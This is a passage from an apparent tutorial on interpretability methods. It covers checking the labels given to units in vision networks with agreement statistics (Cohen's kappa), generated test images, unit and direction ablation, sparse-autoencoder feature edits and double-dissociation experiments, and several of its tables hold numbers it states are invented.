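|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge | 6 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 20 |
| Texture | 3 | 46 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 60 |
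| Shape | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 10 |
| Semantic | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 10 | 60 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 100 |

People agree with the rule's label for 6 + 46 + 4 + 4 = 60 units. Most of these are texture detectors, for which people confirm 46 of the rule's 60 labels. They confirm only 6 of its 20 "edge" labels and call 10 of those 20 units texture detectors, so the "edge" label is usually wrong here.

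### How much agreement is enough?

In this example, a rule that called every unit a texture detector would also agree with people 60 percent of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement of this kind. It compares the observed agreement pₒ with the agreement pₑ that would occur if both sides kept their overall proportions but assigned the labels independently:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. To find pₑ, multiply the two proportions for each label and add the results:

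pₑ = 0.20 · 0.10 + 0.60 · 0.60 + 0.10 · 0.10 + 0.10 · 0.10 = 0.40

With 60 percent observed agreement,

κ = (0.60 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.33

so the rule achieves a third of the possible improvement over chance. The rule that always answers "texture" has a pₑ of 0.60 and a kappa of 0. In a simple random sample of 100 units, the 95 percent interval around 0.33 would run from about 0.17 to 0.49, so a study of this size can't distinguish a weak rule from a moderate one.

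The same correction makes the 79 percent agreement between Gonzalez-Garcia's annotators less impressive. If both gave answers in the average proportions across all classes (80 percent "no", 10 percent "something else", 7 percent "part" and 3 percent "background"), they would have agreed by chance on about 66 percent of the questions, and kappa would be about 0.39. This figure is rough, because the proportions may have been different in the classes they shared. But it suggests that even two experts can often disagree about what a filter responds to.

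A study should report how well the raters agree with one another as well as how well the rule agrees with them. If two raters reach a kappa of only 0.35, a rule that reaches 0.33 with a single rater is about as consistent with people as they are with each other. The rule may still not be good, because the categories may be too vague for these units. If the raters reach 0.80 and the rule still reaches only 0.33, the categories are clear enough and the rule applies them poorly.

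The fair comparison is between the rule's kappa with each rater, averaged over the raters, and the average kappa over all pairs of raters. A rule can agree better with the most common answer of five people than one rater agrees with another, because the most common answer contains less random error than one person's answer.

### Can models replace the raters?

Vision-language models, which process both images and text, could rate every unit in a network at a fraction of the cost of human raters. In their crowdsourcing study, Oikarinen and colleagues scored the five labelling methods both with people and with SigLIP alone. The table gives the average correlation between label and activation for ResNet-50. The human scores use the fixed prior.

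| Labelling method | Scored by SigLIP | Scored by people |
|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.241 | 0.178 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.190 | 0.150 |
| INVERT | 0.187 | 0.126 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.153 | 0.158 |
| MAIA | 0.140 | 0.122 |

Oikarinen and colleagues conclude that the order of the methods remained stable when people did the scoring. The order was identical for the second network they tested, a vision transformer. For ResNet-50, Describe-and-Dissect rose from fourth place to second, but chance could explain part of the change because the human scores have standard errors of about 0.01.

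The winning method used SigLIP to produce its labels, which may have given it an advantage when SigLIP also scored them. Its lead over the runner-up was 27 percent when SigLIP did the scoring and 13 percent when people did. That advantage can't explain the whole result, since the method also led when people scored the labels, but researchers shouldn't rely only on a model to score labels it helped produce.

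*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* compares a language model with people on sparse autoencoder features from an image network. The researchers split each photograph into 16 patches and used one model to caption each patch. The language model Gemma received the captions for five strongly activating images, along with the feature's activation in each patch, and described what the feature responded to. It then used this description to predict the activations for ten other images, five strongly activating and five random. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations.

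Twenty-one people did the same task with the photographs themselves, but for only two features, one for branches and one for water. This took them 25 minutes on average. On branches, people scored 0.51 on average and Gemma scored 0.66. On water, people scored 0.63 and Gemma 0.88. Across 14 images, Gemma's scores correlated with people's at 0.62, so images that were hard for people tended to be hard for Gemma too. With so few images, the 95 percent interval runs from 0.13 to 0.87, so the correlation could be very weak or very strong.

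The results may also make the features look easier to understand than they are. The investigators excluded five participants whose descriptions of both features were missing or very unspecific, such as "I don't know". Some may have been careless, but someone who looked carefully and found no clear concept would give the same answer, so "I don't know" should count as a result in a test of whether people recognise anything. Both features were also among the most strongly activating ones, and half of the test images were top images, so descriptions that are too broad may still score well.

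Relying on captions also limits Gemma. If the caption of a patch mentions "a brown branch" but not the direction of its outline, Gemma can't infer that the feature responds only to vertical edges. The researchers note that newer models could process the images directly.

The evidence therefore supports using models to rank labelling methods and to predict responses to familiar concepts. None of these studies tested whether models can sort units into edge, texture, shape and semantic detectors. A model might, for example, name the object in every crop and label far too many units "semantic". A researcher can test this by having the model label the same 300 units as the human raters, with the same images and options, then comparing the average kappa between the model and the raters with the average kappa among the raters. If the two are similar for every label and depth, the model can label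 the remaining units, with people checking a new random sample whenever the network or the model changes.

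## Does the unit do what its label says?

People and models can only judge what a set of images has in common. A researcher has to change something to find out whether the property they name drives the unit and whether the network relies on the unit, because these are causal questions. Changing the property in an image should change the unit's response if the property drives the unit. If the network relies on the unit to register the property, changing the unit should change the answers that depend on that property.

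A unit can pass either test and fail the other. Suppose a unit responds only to gravel, but every weight leading out of it is zero. Adding gravel to an image changes the unit's output, but removing the unit doesn't change any of the network's answers. Suppose another unit outputs 5 for every image. The later layers were trained with that constant input, so setting it to zero may stop the network from recognizing gravel or anything else, even though gravel has no effect on the unit.

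### Turning a label into new images

Drawn stimuli and tuning curves work for edges and simple shapes, but a "curly dense coat" is hard to draw. An image generator can produce one from the written label. If the label is right, the generated images should activate the unit.

Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, test labels this way. They first keep only units with a clear preference, meaning that the 99th percentile of a unit's responses to photographs is more than 10 times the median. For each of these units they take the 20 most activating photographs, crop them to the active region and group similar crops. CLIP then picks the two phrases from a fixed list that best fit each group. Finally, a version of Stable Diffusion draws new images from each phrase, and the score is

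activation rate = generated images that drive the unit above its 99th percentile / all generated images

The candidate labels for unit 162 in the second-to-last layer of ResNet-18 included "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". Both came from the photographs that activated the unit most, but the first scored 0.26 and the second 0.98.

In the same layer of ResNet-50, Ji and colleagues' method had an average activation rate of 86.3 percent, compared with 57.9 percent for CLIP-Dissect, the best earlier method, and 45.0 percent for Network Dissection. Part of this lead arises because Ji and colleagues discard every label that scores below the initial average and then average the rest. For example, four labels with rates of 0.9, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.3 have an average of 0.60, which rises to 0.85 when the last two are discarded, although no label has improved. Without this verification step, the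 method scored 72.9 percent, which is probably the fairer figure to compare with 57.9. Discarding bad labels is still useful, but the 86.3 percent covers only the labels that were kept, so a researcher who wants to label a whole layer also has to count the units left without one.

The activation rate measures recall on generated images, so it accepts labels that are too narrow, such as "poodle" for a dog detector. It also can't separate the named property from whatever the generator draws with it. A request for a dog usually produces fur as well. To separate the two, the researcher needs images that violate the hypothesis in one respect at a time. These invented responses are for a unit labelled "dog":

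| | Furry | Smooth |
|---|---|---|
| Dog-shaped | 0.9 (a live dog) | 0.2 (a porcelain dog) |
| Not dog-shaped | 0.8 (a fur rug) | 0.1 (a plain rug) |

Fur raises the response by 0.7 in both rows, while a dog's shape raises it by only 0.1 in both columns. If the unit's 99th percentile is 0.7, every live dog passes that threshold and the label "dog" gets an activation rate of 100 percent, even though the unit responds mainly to fur.

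The generator must also be able to produce the kind of image the network was trained on. When Ji and colleagues applied the method to a ResNet-18 trained on satellite photographs, the rate was 75.5 percent, compared with 84.4 percent for a ResNet-18 trained on ordinary scenes. The generated aerial views looked quite unlike real ones. A low rate can therefore result from unrealistic images even when the label is correct.

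### Predicting both ends of the response

A more demanding hypothesis states what should suppress the unit as well as what should activate it. Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, wrote paired hypotheses of this kind for neurons in the monkey visual areas V1 and V4. They used "digital twins", networks trained on monkey recordings to predict how each neuron responds to any image. They kept only the twins whose predictions correlated above 0.4 with recorded responses to new images, which left 438 for V1 neurons and 205 for V4 neurons.

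For each neuron, they ran 1.2 million photographs through the twin and took the 15 that produced the strongest response and the 15 that produced the weakest. The language model Gemini 3.0 Pro read detailed captions of the two sets and wrote a hypothesis about each. An image generator, Imagen 4.0, drew new pictures from the hypotheses. Because the hypotheses were often vague about position, a program rotated, resized and shifted each picture to find the version with the most extreme response. A neuron counted as a success if its response to the best picture passed a given percentile of its responses to photographs. As a control, they applied the same search to random photographs.

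| Area and prediction | Percentile to pass | Pictures from the hypothesis | Random photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4, activating | Above 95th | 96.1% | 8.8% |
| V4, activating | Above 99th | 84.4% | 0.0% |
| V4, suppressing | Below 5th | 97.6% | 13.3% |
| V4, suppressing | Below 1st | 78.9% | 0.0% |
| V1, activating | Above 95th | 96.1% | 8.1% |
| V1, activating | Above 99th | 80.6% | 0.7% |
| V1, suppressing | Below 5th | 56.6% | 23.5% |
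| V1, suppressing | Below 1st | 47.8% | 4.0% |

The suppression figures leave out neurons that are silent for most images, since nothing can push those much lower.

These success rates are more lenient than an activation rate, because only the best picture has to pass. If each of 20 pictures had a 10 percent chance, at least one would pass 88 percent of the time. The random photographs should correct for this, but perhaps not fully. By definition, one random photograph exceeds the 95th percentile 5 percent of the time, and the best of ten would exceed it 40 percent of the time even without the search. The reported 8.8 percent is close to the figure for one photograph, which suggests that the control used fewer attempts than the hypotheses did. The hypotheses still clearly contain real information, because the best of 20 random photographs would pass the 99th percentile only 18 percent of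 the time before any search, far below the reported 84.4 percent.

If a program rotates every picture until the neuron responds, an edge label that names the wrong orientation will also pass the test. Gratings drawn at known angles are still a better way to test edge labels.

Lad and colleagues tested the new pictures on the twins, not on monkeys, so the results depend on how well the twins imitate the neurons. They also warn that the captioning model, the generator and the twins all learned from similar photographs, and that the hypotheses may fail on artwork or scientific images. Researchers who study an artificial network avoid the first problem because they can show each picture to the unit itself.

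### Removing units from a scene classifier

Researchers test whether a network uses a unit by removing it and seeing what the network can no longer do. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) is the fullest study of this kind. They used VGG-16, trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They labelled the 512 units of its last convolutional layer with Network Dissection, using a segmentation program instead of human annotations. The units matched 51 classes of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. One unit matched airplanes, although the training labels named only places such as "runway" and "hangar".

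They then set each unit to zero in turn, without retraining, and measured how well the network could still tell each scene from all the others. They used balanced accuracy, which averages the share of that scene's images that the network recognises and the share of other images that it correctly rejects. Guessing gives 50 percent. They ranked the units on the training images and tested the removals on separate images, so that units that seemed important by luck would not inflate the result.

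The four most important units for "ski resort" had the labels snow, mountain, house and tree. Removing them lowered balanced accuracy from 81.4 to 64.0 percent.

| Units removed | Ski resort against all other scenes | All 365 scenes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

If the network almost never called another scene a ski resort, these figures mean that it recognised about 63 percent of ski resorts at first, 7 percent without the 20 units, and 55 percent with only those 20. The pattern held for the other scenes. Removing the 20 most important units for a scene reduced average balanced accuracy to 53.0 percent, while removing the other 492 instead lowered it by only 3.6 points.

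This is strong evidence that the network relies on a small group of units for each scene, but weaker evidence that the units' labels are correct. Bau and colleagues chose the units by their effect on accuracy and looked at the labels afterwards. Snow and mountains suit a ski resort, but most labels in a scene network suit some scene. A stricter test would predict the effect from the label, for example that removing the "snow" unit will lower accuracy more on snowy scenes than on beaches. In an example closer to this test, Ji and colleagues labelled unit 39 of ResNet-50 "cat eyes" and found that removing it mainly lowered accuracy on cats and their relatives.

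The 2020 study also includes a supplementary analysis that uses stylised images to compare the units' sensitivity to texture and shape. This analysis concerns what the units respond to, since it changes the images but not the units.

In another experiment, Bau and colleagues altered photographs by amounts too small to see, so that the network misclassified them. It classified one altered photograph of a ski resort as a bedroom. The snow, mountain, house and tree units responded less than before, while units for beds, sofas and heads responded where no such things existed. Across 1,000 altered images, the units that changed most were those most important for classifying the original scene and the mistaken one. This fits their account of how the network classifies scenes, but it doesn't isolate the effect of any one unit, because the alteration changes many units at once.

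### Switching units on and off in an image generator

Bau and colleagues tested the "tree" label in a generator trained to produce pictures of churches. Unlike a classifier's units, a generator's units are active before the picture exists, so a "tree" unit may help to draw trees rather than detect them. They found the 20 units in one layer whose activity best matched the trees in the finished pictures, and set them to zero. Across 10,000 pictures, the area covered by trees fell by 53.3 percent. The buildings stayed the same, and where a tree had disappeared, the generator filled in the wall and windows behind it.

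They also set 20 "door" units to a high value at chosen positions. This usually produced a door of a fitting size and style on a building, especially over a window, but almost never in the sky or on a tree.

Here the label predicted both what would disappear and what would appear, which is much stronger evidence for it than a match with finished pictures. But nearly half of the tree area survived, so other units must also draw trees, and the effect of the door units depends on their surroundings. In a similar generator for kitchens, large windows could appear even when the unit labelled "window" was inactive.

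### Do selective units matter more?

Researchers have given different answers to this question partly because they measure a unit's importance in different ways. Bau and colleagues cite two 2018 studies, one led by Ari Morcos and one by Bolei Zhou, as judging a unit by how much removing it lowers the network's mean accuracy. Bau's group instead measures the effect on accuracy for a single class.

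By the estimate above, the network went from recognising 63 percent of ski resorts to 7 percent. Because ski resorts are only one of 365 classes, that loss of 56 percentage points lowers mean accuracy by only 0.15 points. Mean accuracy actually fell by 0.7 points, so roughly four fifths of the drop came from other scenes, most of which lost too little accuracy to notice.

In an invented network with 100 classes, removing a selective unit lowers accuracy by 30 points on one class and has no effect on the others, while removing an unselective unit lowers accuracy by 1 point on every class. Mean accuracy falls by 0.3 points without the selective unit and by 1 point without the unselective one, so the unselective unit seems more important. By the largest loss on any one class, the selective unit is 30 times as important. A study can therefore find little relation between selectivity and mean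 accuracy without contradicting the finding, cited by Gale and colleagues in their work on object detectors, that removing selective units tends to harm the matching classes most. The relevant measure for checking a semantic label is the loss on the matching class, together with the losses on the other classes.

A researcher could also penalise selectivity during training and see whether the network still learns the task. This would show whether a network needs selective units, but not whether a network trained without the penalty uses the ones it has.

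### Do later layers need the layout of the map?

The generic labelling rule uses only the spatial pattern of a unit's activation map. If the network can do its task without that pattern, labels based on it are unlikely to describe what the unit contributes.

Agrawal, Girshick and Malik (2014), in *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition*, tested this on a version of AlexNet. They trained simple classifiers on the activations of each layer to recognise 20 kinds of object. In one condition they shuffled the positions in each unit's activation map, using a new order for each image but the same order for all units. In another they kept only the largest value in each map. They scored the classifiers by mean average precision, which summarises precision over all levels of recall.

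| Layer | Original maps | Positions shuffled | Only the largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 25.1 | 15.1 | 25.4 |
| conv2 | 45.3 | 32.9 | 40.1 |
| conv3 | 50.7 | 41.0 | 54.1 |
| conv4 | 54.5 | 45.2 | 57.0 |
| conv5 | 65.6 | 59.5 | 62.5 |

Shuffling reduced the score by 40 percent in the first layer but only 9 percent in the last. It also brings a map's autocorrelation close to zero, so it would change many of the labels that the generic rule assigns to late units. Keeping only the largest value removes the layout, and therefore any gradient or autocorrelation, yet it reduced the score in the last layer by only 3.1 points. The classifier therefore depended mostly on which units responded, not on where they responded.

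The layout matters a great deal when the classifier has to locate objects as well as name them. In that task, keeping only the largest value lowered the score from 47.6 to 25.4. Agrawal and colleagues also trained new classifiers on the altered maps, so the classifiers could adapt to the missing layout, whereas the network's own later layers learned from intact maps and may rely on the layout more. The results don't show that spatial patterns are useless, but a label derived from them needs a separate test of what the unit does.

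### Why removing a unit may change nothing

If removing a "texture" unit has no effect, the label may be wrong, but there are several other explanations.

The simplest reason why setting a unit's output to zero might change nothing is that the output was already zero. In the last convolutional layer of Agrawal's network, only about 28 percent of the values are above zero, so the test images have to include some that activate the unit.

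Redundancy can also hide a unit's role. Suppose two units each output 1 for gravel, and the next layer detects gravel if their sum is at least 1. Removing either unit alone has no effect, but removing both stops the response. An experimenter who removed one at a time would conclude that neither matters. Agrawal and colleagues found that information about most objects is spread over many units. They ranked the 256 units of the last convolutional layer by usefulness for each class and counted how many a classifier needed to reach 90 percent of its full score. It needed 15 for people, 20 for cats and 100 for cows and sofas.

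Larger networks may also have several ways of reaching the same answer. In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) looked for small sets of connections that are enough to recognise a class in vision transformers, which process an image as a series of patches. When they repeated the search for one class with different images, the sets had a Jaccard index of 0.6 to 0.8, so they shared most of their connections. Żukowska and colleagues interpret this as redundancy, with overlapping sets that can each recognise the class. Part of the variation could come from the search itself, as Méloux and colleagues found for language models.

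Compensation differs from redundancy in that other units change their responses when one is removed. Some networks divide each response by a measure of nearby activity. In a simplified example, a gravel unit outputs 3, a second unit that responds weakly to gravel outputs 1, and the network divides each value by their sum. The second unit then contributes 1/4 = 0.25. Removing the first unit raises that to 1/1 = 1, which hides the loss. A researcher can check for compensation by recording the other units in the same layer before and after the removal, since redundant units would keep the same values.

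Removing a unit can put the network in a state that no real image produces. If a unit always outputs between 4 and 6, setting it to zero shifts everything that depends on it. Accuracy may collapse because later layers relied on the constant part of the output, even if they never used the variation between 4 and 6. Or the shift may lower the scores of the correct class and the competing classes together, which leaves the network's answer unchanged and hides the unit's real contribution. Replacing the unit's output with its mean keeps the constant part and removes only the variation.

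Żukowska and colleagues take the replacement values from a matching image without the object. They make this image by cutting the object out of a photograph and filling the gap with plausible background. They then run it through the network to get the replacement values, though the filled-in region may also affect these values. A researcher could test a texture label in the same way, using a version of the image in which the gravel has become smooth concrete.

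### Removing a direction instead of a unit

When many units share a property, a researcher can remove the property from all of them at once. Write h for the list of a layer's activations and v for a direction of length 1 that represents the property. Then

h′ = h − (h · v) v

has no component along v. If ten units each add 0.1 in that direction, removing one leaves 0.9 of the total, while this subtraction leaves nothing.

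*Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (Oskin, 2026) describes a small language model built from units with an explicit logical form. One unit in the first layer appeared to separate common function words, such as "the", from content words. Removing this unit changed the model's loss by less than 0.001 nats, or at most about 0.1 percent in the typical probability it gave to the correct next word. But removing the direction that the unit tracks increased the loss 148 times as much as removing a random direction of the same size. For a unit that tracked sentence boundaries, the ratio was 228.

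Such ratios can exaggerate the effect, because removing a random direction may do almost no damage. Removing the first direction also did only 1.6 times as much damage at function words as elsewhere, though removing the second did 4.2 times as much at its matching positions. Oskin concludes that a unit's activity can reliably indicate that the model is using a feature even when the model doesn't need that unit. The result comes from a single model of 125 million parameters with an unusual design, so the size of the effect may not carry over to image networks, but the reason for it applies to any network that spreads a property over many units.

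The image model CLIP can misclassify a photograph if someone writes the name of another object on it. Żukowska and colleagues reduced this effect by subtracting directions at selected connections. Large text misled the model in 39.1 percent of cases before the change and 2.8 percent after it, while accuracy on clean photographs fell only from 57.0 to 55.8 percent. Random sets of connections of the same size did not give this pattern, which is good evidence that the chosen connections carry the misleading text.

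Sparse autoencoders provide many candidate directions, each with a feature that a researcher can label. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, describe how to change one feature without disturbing the rest. An autoencoder rebuilds the activations imperfectly, so simply replacing h with the rebuilt version ĥ = D · f + c could change the model's answer even if nobody had touched a feature. They therefore record the error h − ĥ, change the features from f to f′, rebuild the activations and add the error back:

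h′ = (h − ĥ) + D · f′ + c = h + D · (f′ − f)

If f′ equals f, the activations stay exactly as they were. Otherwise they change only along the directions of the edited features.

In one example, CLIP classified a photograph as a blue jay. Suppressing a feature labelled "blue feathers" changed the classification to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue. In another, Stevens and colleagues suppressed a "sand" feature in DINOv2, a model trained on images without labels. A classifier that had marked part of a photograph as sand now marked it as earth or water, and its labels for the rest of the photograph barely changed.

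Both results fit the labels, and the second also shows that the change was local. But Stevens and colleagues present selected examples, which show that the method can work but not how often. The sand example also leaves open whether the feature detects texture or meaning, because removing either the grainy texture or the category "sand" would eliminate the answer "sand". A researcher could test this by measuring the feature's response to images of sand without visible grain and images of other materials with the same grain.

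### A double dissociation for texture and shape

If a researcher removes all the units labelled "texture" and accuracy falls on images that show only texture, the units may be texture detectors, or they may be important for everything. The researcher can tell these apart with a double dissociation, a design from the study of brain injuries. If one injury impairs one ability and spares another, and a second injury does the reverse, general importance can't explain both results.

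For a network, the design needs two sets of test images from the same categories. Texture-only images show patches of an object's surface without the outline, and silhouettes show the outline filled in with black. The network has to recognise both kinds well above chance before any units are removed, because accuracy near chance has little room to fall. The researcher then removes 40 "texture" units and 40 "shape" units from the same layer in separate runs. As a control, the researcher also removes many random sets of 40 units, matched to the labelled ones in average activation, how often they are active and the size of their outgoing weights. In every run, the researcher removes a unit by fixing its value at its mean over the test images.

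These results are invented, for ten categories with 1,000 images of each kind:

| Units removed | Accuracy on texture-only images | Accuracy on silhouettes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 60% |
| 40 "texture" units | 45% | 55% |
| 40 "shape" units | 66% | 38% |
| 40 random units (average of 100 sets) | 67% | 57% |

Removing the texture units costs 25 points on texture-only images and 5 on silhouettes. Removing the shape units costs 4 and 22. The random sets cost 3 points on each test, and suppose that 95 of the 100 cost between 0 and 7. Only the two large losses then lie outside what a random set would do. The difference between the two patterns is

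(25 − 5) − (4 − 22) = 38 points

With 1,000 images, each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so chance can't explain a difference this large. This pattern supports both labels. Other patterns, also invented, would support other conclusions. Each cell gives the loss on texture-only images, then the loss on silhouettes.

| "Texture" units removed | "Shape" units removed | Likely interpretation |
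|---|---|---|
| 24 / 23 | 22 / 25 | Both groups matter, but the labels don't separate their roles |
| 4 / 21 | 5 / 22 | Both groups serve shape, so the "texture" label is wrong |
| 25 / 5 | 3 / 3 | The "texture" label has support, and the "shape" label remains untested |
| 5 / 23 | 24 / 4 | The labels are the wrong way round |
| 3 / 3 | 3 / 3 | The labels are wrong, or other units can take over |

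The generic rule could well produce the fourth pattern, because it can mislabel an edge unit as a texture detector and reject a fur detector. If the last pattern occurs, the researcher can remove larger sets of units, say 80 and then 160, to see whether a difference appears when fewer spare units remain.

A successful result supports a group's label but doesn't show that every unit in the group is labelled correctly. Ten good texture detectors could cause the whole 25-point loss even if the other 30 units are mislabelled. To check, the researcher can divide the 40 units at random into four groups of ten and remove each group separately. If the labels are mostly right, removing any one group should reduce performance on texture-only images, unless redundancy hides the effect. If only one group's removal reduces performance, most of the labels are in doubt.

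The design suits texture and shape because a network could in principle lose one and keep the other. Removing edge detectors from an early layer should hurt performance on both tests, because later units build both textures and outlines from edges. For these detectors, it is better to compare images whose edges have the preferred orientation with images whose edges don't. For semantic labels, the researcher can check that removing the "dog" units hurts recognition of dogs more than recognition of cats, and that removing the "cat" units does the reverse.
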